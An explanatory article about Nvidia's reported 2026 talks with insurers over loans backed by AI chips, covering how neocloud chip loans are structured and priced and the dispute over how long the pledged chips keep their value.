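# Nvidia's talks with insurers about loans backed by its AI chips

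## What was reported in September 2026

On 29 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had held talks with insurers about having them take on part of the risk of loans secured by its AI chips, which the lender can seize and sell if the borrower stops paying. Nvidia designs most of the processors that train and run large AI models, and it was then the world's most valuable listed company. The article, *Nvidia turns to insurers to spread the risk of AI build-out* (2026), presented the talks as a new way to bring Wall Street's money into the AI boom. The talks were at an early stage and might not lead to a deal.

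Nearly everything public about the talks comes from one Financial Times article and the newspaper's News Briefing podcast. The Swedish business site Realtid, in one of the fuller accounts, *Nvidia vill skjuta över AI-risken på försäkringsbolagen*, reports that the newspaper's sources were unnamed people with knowledge of the discussions. Dina (2026), writing for the technology site The Next Web in *Nvidia talks to insurers about loans backed by its AI chips*, adds that the site had not independently verified the report. Several other outlets repeated the same facts, but they all took them from the Financial Times, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

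### The loans and the idea of insuring them

An AI chip, or GPU (graphics processing unit), is a processor suited to the huge number of similar calculations that an AI model needs. Nvidia usually sells its chips in complete servers or racks. A server with eight of its H100 chips, a model from 2022, cost about $320,000 new, based on figures from the valuation company Barkr AI quoted by Realtid. A data centre may hold thousands of such servers.

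Amazon, Google and Microsoft can pay for a good part of this out of their own earnings, but neoclouds cannot. These young companies, of which CoreWeave and Nebius are the best known, buy AI chips and rent out the computing power to AI developers, start-ups and large technology companies. CNA's *Nvidia turmoil marks the end of easy money for the AI trade* explains that many have small balance sheets and depend heavily on outside finance. Lambda, a neocloud in which Nvidia has invested, borrowed $917 million in August 2026 to buy Nvidia's chips, Dina reports, and later signed for another $1 billion of private debt for a further chip deal.

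In a chip-backed loan, the lender receives rights over the equipment and, depending on the contract, over the revenue it earns. Exame's *Como chips de IA viraram lastro para para empréstimos e dívidas bilionárias* (2026) distinguishes two sources of repayment. Normally, the borrower pays its instalments with income from renting out computing power. The lender turns to the collateral only after a default, when it has to recover what it can from the machines.

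One idea Nvidia discussed was an insurance policy for that second situation. It would pay only if a neocloud defaulted and the resold chips brought in less than the debt. The insurer would pay nothing if chip prices collapsed but the neocloud kept paying, or if the neocloud failed while chips were scarce, when the lender might sell them for more than it was owed. Such a policy is a form of credit insurance, which covers a lender's losses when a borrower defaults. In the version Nvidia discussed, the lender would sell the collateral first and the insurer would cover some or all of the remaining debt.

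The two conditions are linked, though, because a neocloud is most likely to fail when demand for computing power drops, which is also when few people want to buy used chips. 卜 raises this objection in *英伟达接触保险公司，为AI芯片融资分担风险*, a commentary on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, arguing that in a wave of neocloud defaults, insurers would face more failures and worse collateral at the same time.

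The Financial Times also compared the structures Nvidia had looked at with residual value insurance, which start-ups such as Forward Compute and American Compute have begun to sell. This insurance pays if equipment is worth less than a stated sum at a stated later date. Unlike credit insurance, it can pay even if no one defaults. The published accounts do not make clear which of the two Nvidia would end up with, or whether it would want a mix of both.

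An insurer has to estimate what a used chip will sell for several years from now. Dina reports that Nvidia had therefore given at least one insurer figures on the depreciation of its chips and forecasts of what computing power will be worth in later years. Thomas Galbraith, the founder of Barkr AI, told the Financial Times that Nvidia needs valuation data to attract outside capital, because lenders want to know what income an asset brings in and what they could sell it for over time. Nvidia sells the chips, so an insurer that took its depreciation figures on trust would be relying on the party with the most to gain from optimistic ones. No published account describes how the figures were used.

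### The parties and what each of them wants

According to Realtid, the idea behind the talks is that Nvidia wants to sell its chips beyond the technology giants, and smaller buyers need loans. Ingemar Lanevi, Nvidia's head of financial solutions, leads the work. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, has long argued that investors should treat chips as an "investable asset class", roughly as they treat aircraft, which are also expensive and long-lived and which airlines seldom pay for alone. Dina quotes the company from the podcast as calling AI infrastructure "uniquely productive, durable and fungible". Fungible here means that another customer can use a chip that one customer gives up. An insurer's backing would support this argument more than any statement from Nvidia could, since the insurer would lose its own money if the chips turned out to be less durable than advertised.

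Nvidia can also back a deal with a guarantee, a promise to pay if another company does not or if an asset proves to be worth too little. It has offered to guarantee part of some deals under an August 2026 plan to raise more than $500 billion for its customers, described in Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026). Nvidia says on its blog that its support is up to 25% of an opportunity, project by project, and should complement "independent underwriting", which is lenders' and insurers' own assessment of risk.

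Broadcom, a rival chip designer, has given a guarantee that closely resembles the insurance under discussion. In October 2026 Blackstone, an investment firm, and three banks announced a $63 billion financing of Broadcom's chips and networking equipment, which the AI company Anthropic will lease. According to Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026), if Anthropic defaults and the equipment is sold to a new buyer, Broadcom pays any gap between the sale price and 72.5% of what Anthropic still owed on the lease. If Anthropic owed $100 and the equipment sold for $60, Broadcom would pay $12.50, bringing the total recovered to $72.50. The other $27.50 would be lost.

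An insurer could write the same formula into a policy, and the insurer would then pay instead of the chipmaker. A slump in AI that pushes a chip buyer into default also hurts the chipmaker's sales, so a chipmaker's guarantee comes due when the chipmaker can least afford it. An insurer with a large business in houses, cars and ships is better able to pay, provided it has not taken on too much of the same risk elsewhere. The insurer also charges a premium, whereas a chipmaker may give its guarantee away to win a sale.

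Insurance appeals to neoclouds because it could get them a loan on better terms, or a loan at all. Quentin Saleur, the chief executive of Forward Compute, told the Financial Times that large buyers of computing power do not want to depend on a neocloud that might fail. He thinks insurance could make a small neocloud as safe a choice for them as Amazon or Google. Saleur sells such insurance, and his claim is somewhat overstated, because a policy that repays a lender does not help a customer whose supplier goes bankrupt mid-project. The policy would also need to cover the customer's loss.

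Lenders include banks, private credit funds and insurers, and they want to be repaid without having to sell used servers. Life insurers owe annuity payments decades into the future and look for long-term investments whose income matches them, which is why Fortune (2026) counts insurers and pension funds among the natural buyers of data centre debt. According to Observer, Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, told an analyst in October that some of the firm's insurance clients were weighing whether to sell a technology company's bonds and buy debt secured on equipment leased to that same company. An insurer that buys such debt pays cash upfront and earns interest. In the arrangement that Nvidia discussed, the insurer would instead collect a premium and pay only if the loan went bad. An insurance group can do both, in which case it may lose money on both the debt and the insurance if a single neocloud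 fails.

Insurers have a reason to consider the idea, because data centres are a growing source of premiums at a time when the industry worries about a downturn. Hindustan Times' *Data centres are straining the insurance market* reports that the reinsurer Swiss Re expects premiums tied to data centres to grow from $11 billion to $24 billion a year by 2030. Those premiums mostly pay for protection against risks such as storms, fires and hacking, which insurers have long experience of pricing. They don't have that experience with the resale value of a four-year-old AI chip. Lee Harris, the Financial Times' insurance correspondent, said on the podcast that many large traditional insurers were already at their limit for exposure to AI companies.

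Nvidia was working on one possible structure with Howden Re, a reinsurance broker that is part of Howden, a global insurance broker. Howden declined to comment to the Financial Times. A broker ordinarily carries none of the risk itself. It helps to design the cover, finds companies willing to take a share, and earns a commission if they sign. Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. A company that has sold policies passes on part of its liability to another company. Darr, Kaminski and Waller (2026) give this definition for Guy Carpenter, another reinsurance broker, in *Broker Overview*. Reinsurance is routine for large data centres, some of which are worth more than the market can comfortably absorb in one policy, so dozens of insurers and reinsurers often share the cover, as Howden explained in The Business Times' *US$7 trillion data-centre boom is creating gaps in insurance cover in Apac*.

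Nvidia seems to have expected the same problem. Because the deals might be too big for the balance sheets of even large insurers, it explored whether insurers could pass some of the loan risk on to hedge funds and other alternative investors. It also considered groups in which insurers, hedge funds and asset managers would back financing deals together. Dina writes that Nvidia considered joining these groups, while Schmal (2026), in *NVIDIA-Aktie*, an article for the German site finanzen.net, says only that the groups were under consideration. This difference matters because a member would presumably keep a share of the losses.

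### What the report left open

None of the published accounts names an insurer. They report that "at least one" received Nvidia's data but don't give an exact number. They also omit the sum insured, the premium, how much of a loss the lender would bear before the insurer paid, how many years a policy would run, and which generations of chip it would cover.

It is also unclear who would pay the premium. If the neocloud pays, directly or through its interest rate, the insurance has to save it more on the loan than the premium costs. If Nvidia pays, the arrangement is more like a discount on the chips, and a neocloud might take out a loan it would have refused if it had to cover the premium itself.

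The largest gap concerns Nvidia's own guarantees. Schmal suggests that some of the credit obligations from the build-out could in future sit outside Nvidia's balance sheet, and Realtid's headline describes Nvidia as pushing AI risk onto insurers. Nvidia may intend this, but it does not follow from the reported facts. If a bank lends to a neocloud without a guarantee from Nvidia, the bank bears the risk. Insuring that loan moves risk from the bank to the insurer and does not change Nvidia's obligations. Nvidia sheds risk only if the policy replaces a guarantee it has given or would otherwise have to give.

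By Schmal's figures, Nvidia's maximum exposure under guarantees is $108.5 billion, of which $105 billion relates to a data centre lease for OpenAI in Ohio. A policy of the reported kind would not affect that commitment, because OpenAI is an AI developer rather than a neocloud and a lease is not a chip-backed loan. The policy would be more useful to Nvidia in place of new guarantees, or in addition to them in deals where 25% is too little for the lender. The published accounts do not say which of these uses, if either, the talks were about.

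### From October to early December 2026

No known news report published up to 6 December 2026 describes a signed policy or any further developments in the talks. This is only weak evidence that the talks failed, because companies have little reason to announce a private insurance contract, and an insurer could have mentioned the subject to its investors without any newspaper reporting it.

Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about his private life, one of which raised questions about exports of Nvidia's chips to China. Four days later, *Nvidia's AI financing machine may survive Huang, but with less risk appetite* (2026), an article on the Bangladeshi site bdnews24, reported that no deal had yet been announced under the $500 billion plan, although Nvidia's partners were still discussing some. Huang was back as chief executive on 23 November, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang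 returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026), so the talks, if they were still going on, had regained their most prominent advocate.

In late October, 72news.ru's *Bloomberg сообщил о перегреве кредитного рынка из-за инвестиций в ИИ* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that direct lenders were also trying to move part of their AI risk to insurers, many of which had already used up their limits for data centres.

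Two chip-backed loans that banks were trying to sell to investors that autumn relied on older forms of protection. One was for the Indonesian company Zankore, which sought $3.1 billion to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had agreed to buy any computing power that Zankore could not sell, up to 100 megawatts, for six years. The banks had hoped to finish selling the loan by the end of October, but Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny* reports that they missed that date. The terms of Nvidia's promise were still unsettled, and new American export rules were also an obstacle. Insurance against default might have helped with the unsettled promise, but it would not have helped with the export rules.

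CoreWeave's banks were preparing a $4.5 billion loan at the end of November. Investors expected it to carry an investment-grade rating, which many institutions require before they lend, because Meta had contracted to use the chips. But the market price of protection against default by CoreWeave itself implied a chance of more than 70% that it would fail to pay within five years, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*. That price reflects investors' nervousness as well as their forecasts, so the true chance may be much lower. Still, any insurer that Nvidia approached in September would have seen that price before signing in December.

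## How a loan backed by AI chips works

In late November 2026, one of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded 18%, while its bankers were discussing a rate of 7 to 7.5% for the new loan tied to Meta, according to The Business Times. Its older chip-backed loans were trading at about face value. Investors doubted that CoreWeave would survive but would still lend against its chips at less than half the interest rate. The chip-backed loans are cheaper because a separate company holds the pledged chips and the customer contract, so CoreWeave's other creditors cannot easily reach them.

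This arrangement dates from 2023, though some lenders had financed computing hardware earlier. Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), published on the website of the investment firm Wing, mentions loans to the computing company Crusoe from 2019 and smaller ones against cryptocurrency mining machines. CoreWeave began as a miner of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The investment firm Magnetar put $50 million into it in November 2021, and in August 2023 Magnetar and Blackstone led a $2.3 billion loan to CoreWeave that put chips and customer contracts in a separate company. They reportedly lent about 70 cents for each dollar of hardware. It was the first such loan on this scale, and it was expensive. In its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) gives the loan's effective interest rate as 15%, compared with 7% for the newest chip-backed loan listed.

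### From the customer contract to the last repayment

The process usually starts when a neocloud signs a contract with a customer such as Meta, which promises to pay for a certain amount of computing capacity for several years, whether or not it uses it. Lenders call this an offtake or take-or-pay contract. These contracts usually last five years, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), an article by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also advises lenders to neoclouds. The customer may pay part of the price upfront. CoreWeave's customers typically prepay 15–25% of a contract's value, according to Data Gravity, which cites the company's stock market prospectus.

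The neocloud then sets up a new company to buy the chips and serve the contract. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the American securities regulator, lists a subsidiary called CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII as the borrower of the company's $8.5 billion loan of March 2026. Because the subsidiary is a separate company, the creditors of CoreWeave's other businesses should have no claim on the chips if CoreWeave goes bankrupt for reasons unconnected with them. If the chips earned too little to repay the loan, the lenders could not normally ask CoreWeave for the rest, because it guarantees the loan only against specified "bad acts", a term that usually means misconduct such as fraud.

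The subsidiary can draw the loan in stages until June 2027, as it buys and installs servers, and pays 0.5% a year on whatever it has not yet drawn. According to CoreWeave's announcement, the subsidiary could initially borrow about $7.5 billion, and the rest only as the equipment reached "stabilization", which roughly means that the equipment is running and earning as planned.

In return, the subsidiary pledges nearly everything it owns to the lenders, and its immediate parent pledges all the shares in it. The most valuable asset besides the servers is the customer contract. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) puts the Meta contracts behind this loan at $19 billion or more, over twice the debt, though that money also has to cover electricity and other running costs. The pledge of shares lets the lenders take over the whole company, with its contract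 in force and its machines running, instead of removing the servers.

Once the servers are working, the customer's payments cover the running costs first, then the interest and repayments. The neocloud can keep what is left if it has met the loan's conditions. The subsidiary repays the March loan in monthly instalments, most of which begin after the drawing period, and must finish by March 2032. It must also hold a cash reserve of about three months of interest, repayments and operating costs, and protect itself against a rise in rates on at least 95% of the part of the loan with a floating interest rate.

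According to the filing, missed payments, bankruptcy, default on certain other debts and certain adverse events affecting the main contracts all count as default. Lenders can therefore act on problems with the customer contract before the borrower misses a payment.

### How much a lender will lend

Lenders use two ratios to decide on the size of a loan. The first compares the debt with the collateral, and the second compares the cash coming in with the payments going out:

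**Loan-to-value ratio = loan ÷ value of the collateral**

**Debt service coverage ratio = cash earned in a period ÷ interest and principal due in that period**

The cash in the second formula is the income left after running costs. At a coverage ratio of exactly 1, all of it goes to the lender, so any shortfall in income leads to a missed payment.

A hypothetical loan shows how the ratios work. A neocloud buys AI chips for $100 million, paying $25 million itself and borrowing $75 million, so the loan-to-value ratio is 75%. It repays $15 million of principal at the end of each year for five years. Suppose interest is 8% a year and the customer contract brings in $28 million a year after running costs.

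| Year | Repayment | Interest | Total due | Coverage ratio | Still owed at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15m | $6.0m | $21.0m | 1.33 | $60m |
| 2 | $15m | $4.8m | $19.8m | 1.41 | $45m |
| 3 | $15m | $3.6m | $18.6m | 1.51 | $30m |
| 4 | $15m | $2.4m | $17.4m | 1.61 | $15m |
| 5 | $15m | $1.2m | $16.2m | 1.73 | $0 |

The neocloud has the least room for a shortfall at the beginning of the loan. In the first year it can lose a quarter of its cash, $7 million out of $28 million, and still make its loan payments. By the fifth year it can lose more than 40%, because it owes less interest.

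Nishball and colleagues report that when Nvidia has promised to buy capacity that a neocloud cannot rent out, banks look for a coverage ratio of at least 1.3, particularly in the first few years, and that this typically corresponds to a loan of 70–80% of the collateral's value. Banks calculate the ratio as if Nvidia were the only customer, at the low prices it has promised, so a neocloud that finds other customers should have a higher ratio.

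The two ratios can allow different loan amounts. Suppose the invented contract brought in only $24 million a year. With a required coverage of 1.3, the neocloud could spend at most $18.5 million on debt payments in the first year, which would support a loan of about $66 million. The bank would lend that amount, even though 75% of the chips' price is $75 million. According to CoreWeave's accounts, the amount it can draw on its March loan depends on both the purchase price of the equipment and projected debt service coverage.

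The "value" in the loan-to-value ratio is therefore often what the chips cost when new, and a loan agreement may not require anyone to check what they would sell for later. Data Gravity searched the agreement for a $2.6 billion loan that CoreWeave took in August 2026 and found no mention of "appraisal", "residual value" or "loan-to-value". The agreement does use the term "GPU Depreciated Amount", which suggests that it reduces the chips' value on a schedule. A word search could miss a valuation test under another name. If the agreement has no such test, the market price of the chips could fall below the debt without putting the borrower in default, provided the customers kept paying.

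The repayment schedule protects the lender against such a fall. In the example loan, selling the chips would have to raise $60 million after one year to cover the remaining principal, but only $30 million after three. Lenders are betting that the debt will shrink faster than the price of the chips, so a loan repaid in instalments is safer for them than one with a large sum due at the end.

### What the lender can do after a default

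After a default, the lenders can demand immediate repayment and take control of the pledged company. How much they recover depends largely on whether the neocloud or the customer failed.

If the neocloud collapses but the customer still needs the capacity, the lenders' main task is to keep the servers running. They can bring in another operator or sell the company to one, and the customer's payments can go on repaying the debt. The resale price of the chips may then hardly matter. But if the servers stop working, the customer may have the right to stop paying or to leave. The three-month cash reserve in CoreWeave's March loan gives the lenders some time to prevent an interruption.

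The lenders are worse off if the customer has stopped paying, because the chips they hold then bring in no income until they can rent them to someone else at the going rate. If the hypothetical neocloud defaulted just after its second repayment, it would owe $45 million. Renting the chips to new customers for $12 million a year after running costs would take almost four years to cover that, even without interest, and the chips would be about six years old by then. While they looked for those customers, the lenders would also have to pay for electricity and engineers, and often for space in somebody else's data centre.

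The lenders' other option is to sell the chips, which would end their exposure to future rental prices but lock in their loss. According to Data Gravity, they would get more from a buyer who kept the servers in place than from one who had to remove, test and reinstall them.

A good customer contract makes all of this less likely, but it also leaves the lenders relying on one or two companies. KSL's *Private credit roundup*, a Reuters report from October 2026, warns that repayment may depend on a few large customers honouring and renewing their contracts.

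### What the loans cost

The interest rate on a floating-rate loan is a benchmark rate, which moves with the market, plus a fixed margin, which pays the lender for risk. The benchmark here is SOFR, the cost of borrowing dollars overnight against American government bonds. Lenders quote margins in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a margin of 225 adds 2.25 percentage points to the annual rate.

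The loans below all finance servers with AI chips, but they depend on different customers.

| Loan | Who pays for the capacity | Rating | Margin in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, $8.5 billion, March 2026 | Meta | A3 / A (low) | 225 |
| CoreWeave, $3.1 billion, May 2026 | Two large customers below investment grade | Ba2 / BB+ | 450 |
| CoreWeave, $2.6 billion, August 2026 | Several companies, with contracts averaging three years | Ba2 / BB+ | 550 |
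| Lambda, $926 million, August 2026 | One investment-grade customer | Baa2 | 300 |
| CoreWeave, $4.3 billion, on offer in early December 2026 | Meta | Investment grade expected | 325 |

The first rating in each pair is from Moody's. A3 is three steps above the lowest investment-grade rating, and Ba2 is two steps below it. CoreWeave as a whole is rated below investment grade, so the March loan's A3 rating depends on Meta's payments. The loan's fixed-rate portion cost 5.9%. Nishball and colleagues compare that with yields of about 5% on Meta's own five-year bonds and about 10% on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. They interpret the 0.9 percentage points that lenders charged above Meta's yield as the price of the risk that CoreWeave fails to build and run the servers properly.

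The May loan had the same parent company and similar equipment as the March loan, but twice the margin. The capacity was for two large customers without investment-grade ratings, according to CoreWeave's announcement. The lenders also got more protection. CoreWeave guarantees the May loan in full, and the borrower must keep its coverage ratio at 1.35 or higher, according to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Lenders accepted a minimum of 1.15 for the March loan, where Meta was the paying customer. At 1.15, a borrower can lose 13% of its cash and still make its payments, and at 1.35 it can lose 26%.

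In August the margin rose again, to 550 basis points, although the ratings were the same as in May. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that the banks first offered the loan at a margin of 425 to 450 basis points and a price of 99 cents on the dollar, and later discussed 97 cents. At 97 cents, an investor pays $97 for $100 of debt, which raises the return further. The customers reportedly include Anthropic and two trading firms, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading.

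The main difference from the May loan is probably the length of the contracts. The contracts average about three years, while the loan runs for about five, so lenders depend on customers renewing or on CoreWeave finding others. In the invented loan, $30 million would still be unpaid if the customer left after three years. CoreWeave (2026) presents the structure as a sign that lenders are confident in long-term demand for chips. They may be, but they charged an extra percentage point for the risk.

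Loan investors had begun to resist AI deals that month, which could also explain part of the increase. But Lambda, a smaller neocloud, was selling a loan in the same week, and its margin fell from the 375 basis points it had offered at most to 300, as Lambda (2026) announced on 12 August, two days after CoreWeave closed its loan at 550. Lambda had one investment-grade customer and would repay its loan in full by the end of 2030, with repayments matched to the payments under the contract.

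Lambda set the size of its loan at $926 million on 12 August, and Lambda (2026) confirms that the loan closed at that size on 27 August. Some press reports give $917 million, a figure from a Bloomberg report of 10 August, when the loan was still being sold. The Next Web's *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips* summarises that report. Lambda's further $1 billion of private debt is for chips that Microsoft will lease, according to The Next Web's *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (2026).

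Lambda does not name the customer behind the $926 million loan, but an unnamed source told Bloomberg that it is Nvidia. If so, Nvidia sells Lambda the chips, owns part of the company and pays the rent that repays the lenders. Nvidia's AA rating means it is a very reliable payer. If the source is right, the customer's credit cannot fully explain the loan's price, because the loan was rated only Baa2 and cost more than the one tied to Meta in March. Lenders presumably also considered whether Lambda could deliver.

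The December loan is further evidence that the borrower matters. Meta was again the customer and the structure was much the same as in March, but the margin was 325 basis points instead of 225. The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta* reports that the banks were also offering the loan at a discount, for 98.5 to 99 cents on the dollar. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2032 were then yielding about 16.7%. The company's troubles and the general retreat from AI debt had made even a Meta-backed loan more expensive, but they had added only one percentage point to the margin.

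The customer's credit seems to affect the margin more than the chips do. Within five months, CoreWeave paid margins from 225 to 550 basis points on broadly similar hardware, while three neoclouds with investment-grade customers paid 225, 250 (Nebius, on a $775 million loan in July) and 300. These few loans also differ in length, guarantees and timing, so they can't show exactly how much each factor contributes. The chips matter more when the contract ends before the debt does, as in CoreWeave's August loan, because the lender then needs the chips to keep earning money after the contract ends.

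### Why weaker neoclouds struggle to borrow

A neocloud without an investment-grade customer has little to offer a lender except the chips and its own promise to pay. Nishball and colleagues write that lenders require a contract or guarantee from an investment-grade technology company, and that their appetite "drops off almost entirely" without one. SemiAnalysis sells price data and advice to lenders who want to enter this market, so it has some interest in describing the problem as severe. But Data Gravity gives a similar picture, reporting that small neoclouds without such a contract are still quoted rates 800 to 900 basis points over the benchmark, about what it estimates CoreWeave paid on its first loan in 2023.

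Part of the difficulty is that each party waits for the others. A customer wants evidence that the neocloud can pay the deposits on its equipment. The investors who might supply that money want the neocloud to have a customer and a lender first, and the lender wants it to have a customer. Data centre owners prefer a tenant that already has a customer, investors and a lender.

Demand can be strong even without a suitable contract. In July 2026, Nishball and colleagues found that computing capacity on short contracts was so scarce that some neoclouds could ask customers to pay the full price in advance. Many of these customers are start-ups, or companies that run finished AI models for others and will not commit for longer than a year. A lender with a five-year loan cannot rely on them to still be buying capacity in the third year, however much they are willing to pay now.

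These neoclouds can use unsecured debt instead, but it consumes much of their profit. In a SemiAnalysis model, raising the cost of funding from 5.62% to 10% cuts a neocloud's pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. They also need more cash upfront. Data Gravity estimates that a four-year contract for 1,024 chips at $3.25 an hour each is worth about $117 million, and that an unrated company would have to pay roughly $30 million of that before using the chips.

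With a margin of 850 basis points instead of 225, the invented neocloud would pay about $4.7 million more in interest on $75 million in the first year, and about $14 million more over the five years. If insurance could cut its margin to 225, the neocloud could pay up to about $14 million in premiums over the five years without losing money on the policy.

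## What pledged chips would fetch, and for how long

If the neocloud in the example loan defaulted just after its second repayment, its lender would need to recover $45 million from chips that had cost $100 million two years earlier. Nvidia and the lenders it hopes to attract disagree about whether two-year-old chips would fetch that much. The public argument is usually about how long a chip lasts, which can mean how long it works, how long its owner takes to depreciate it, how long customers will pay to rent it, or how long it keeps a good resale price. A lender that has to sell the chips after a default gets only their resale price on that day.

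### Working life, accounting life, rent and resale price

AI chips usually still work when their owners retire them. Google's cloud business switched off its last P100s, an early Nvidia AI chip, in September 2026, nine years after the launch. Microsoft's cloud business retired the later V100 after eight years. Zeoli (2026) writes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that chip failure was not the reason in either case.

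*Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) gives a more worrying failure rate of about 9% a year. It comes from a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s, in which faulty chips and memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Zeoli objects that Meta was counting interruptions, and that a restart fixes most memory errors. On Delta, a research cluster with just over 1,000 A100s and H100s, technicians replaced 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s a year. Those rates are based on only six replacements in all, but replacements are a better measure of working life than interruptions.

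A chip's useful life can end before the hardware fails if software stops supporting it. In August 2025 Nvidia released a version of CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to run on its chips, without support for the V100's generation, which was then eight years old.

The accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads the cost of its servers. Microsoft and Google use six years and Meta five and a half, according to Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026). Amazon also used six but went back to five for some servers, which cut its profit by $677 million in the first nine months of 2025. Meta lengthened its accounting life to five and a half years, which raised its profit by reducing its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Feeley's *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (2026). The investor Michael Burry has accused the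 large cloud companies of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. A longer accounting life changes the profit a company reports but doesn't change what a buyer would pay for its servers.

The rent for a chip falls long before the chip fails. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and by September 2026 the going rate was $1.02 to $1.58, a drop of about 18% a year. Zeoli estimates that electricity and data centre space cost about $0.40 an hour, so the A100 still earns around three times what it costs to run. Its owner would have reason to switch it off if the rent fell below the running cost, or if a newer chip could earn much more from the same electricity.

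Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025) bases much of its case against old chips on their electricity use. Each new generation does more work per watt, so a data centre with a fixed power supply can earn more by replacing its old chips. The article argued that H100s would become uneconomical in such data centres once Blackwell, the next generation, was available in volume. But H100 rents, which were about $2.10 an hour at the time, rose in 2026.

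One reason may be that old and new chips often can't use the same data halls. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* explains that older halls supply about 20 kilowatts per rack and use air cooling, while a large Blackwell rack needs 120 to 140 kilowatts and liquid cooling. The owner of an old hall has to choose between renting out A100s and paying for a rebuild.

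The resale price depends on the rents buyers expect in future. On Zeoli's figures, an H100 rented out 70% of the time at $2.35 an hour earns about $12,000 a year after running costs. Ignoring interest, a buyer who expects two more years of that income would pay up to $24,000, and one who expects four would pay up to $48,000. If buyers come to expect two years instead of four, the resale price can halve even though the current rent stays the same.

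### Nvidia's case and the lenders' doubts

In the August 2026 blog post about its $500 billion financing plan, Nvidia says that customers still sign multi-year contracts for the A100, six years after its launch, and concludes that the chip's economic life is approaching a decade. The price of one-year contracts for the H100 rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The median price without a long commitment rose from about $2.00 to $2.70 between October and June.

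The company expects this to last because its chips can pass easily from one customer to another and because CUDA updates let installed chips do more work. At a conference in Berlin that autumn, Huang said that the cycle people once thought lasted four years probably lasts eight or more, according to Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*.

Chip owners have given some evidence that older chips hold their value. CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, Tom's Hardware reports, and its chief executive said the company had found a new customer for a batch of H100s from an expired contract, at 95% of the original price. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. These owners benefit if investors believe that chips last, but the 2029 contract is stronger evidence than a forecast because a customer has agreed to pay.

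Nvidia's rental figures are less impressive over a longer period. One-year H100 contracts hit their lowest price in October 2025, according to Zeoli, and an H100 had rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. A lender who had relied on the 2023 rent would have lost most of the expected income within about two years, even though the chips still worked. Rents later recovered, but that would not have helped a borrower that had already defaulted.

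Reuters reported on 1 October 2026 that some lenders wanted stronger guarantees from Nvidia than it had first proposed. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, said that banks typically assume chips lose their value over three to four years. A banker told Reuters that there was too little history to lend against what chips would be worth in the distant future. Andrew Chang of the rating agency S&P accepted that Nvidia's chips had so far worked for well over five years, but said that S&P still took "a conservative view of the value of those chips".

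Chang's position is consistent, because a chip can earn a modest rent for ten years and still be poor collateral in its fourth year if its price has fallen faster than the debt has been repaid. Lenders also use three to four years as a cautious assumption when deciding how much to lend, and they may privately expect the chips to earn money for longer.

In reply, Nvidia cited the cloud companies' accounting lives, which are weak evidence about resale prices for the reason given above. It also cited Barkr's finding that the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, could have a useful life of 9 to 10 years. This must be a forecast, because the rack is too new for anyone to have observed how it ages. The A100 has a six-year history, but demand for AI computing grew unusually fast for much of that time.

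Rental contracts are priced as if rents will fall. In July 2026, Nishball and colleagues, in their model of Nvidia's guarantees, put the price of renting a GB300 at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 on a six-year one. Rents that start at $6.75 would have to fall by roughly a fifth each year to average $4.00 over six years, which is close to how fast rents for the A100 fell.

Better software could raise or lower rents. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out AI chips, argues that each watt of computing becomes more valuable as models improve, because it produces more useful work. Barkr warns lenders that more efficient methods could instead cut the chip-hours each task needs faster than demand for AI grows. It also warns that inference chips from Google, Amazon and others, designed to run finished models, could take over the work that older Nvidia chips now do.

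### Rents and resale prices in the autumn of 2026

In October, rents were still 35% higher than in January for the H100, 120% higher for the B200, which is a Blackwell chip, and 160% higher for the H200. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports these figures, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took from the price tracker Ornn. The H200 is essentially an H100 with much more memory, and Barkr says memory now often limits how well a chip can run large models. Two chips of the same generation can therefore hold their value very differently.

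Rents began to fall in November. On 16 November the American government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Asian operators that had counted on Chinese customers tried to find American ones instead, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. An hour on a B300, a more powerful Blackwell chip, cost 7% less on 24 November than at the end of October, but still 58% more than a year before.

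SpaceX made larger cuts. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that it lowered its price for small groups of Blackwell chips by 20–35%. It was also looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s because Anthropic was reportedly not renewing its lease. It was asking for about $5 an hour, when Ornn's market price was $6.53.

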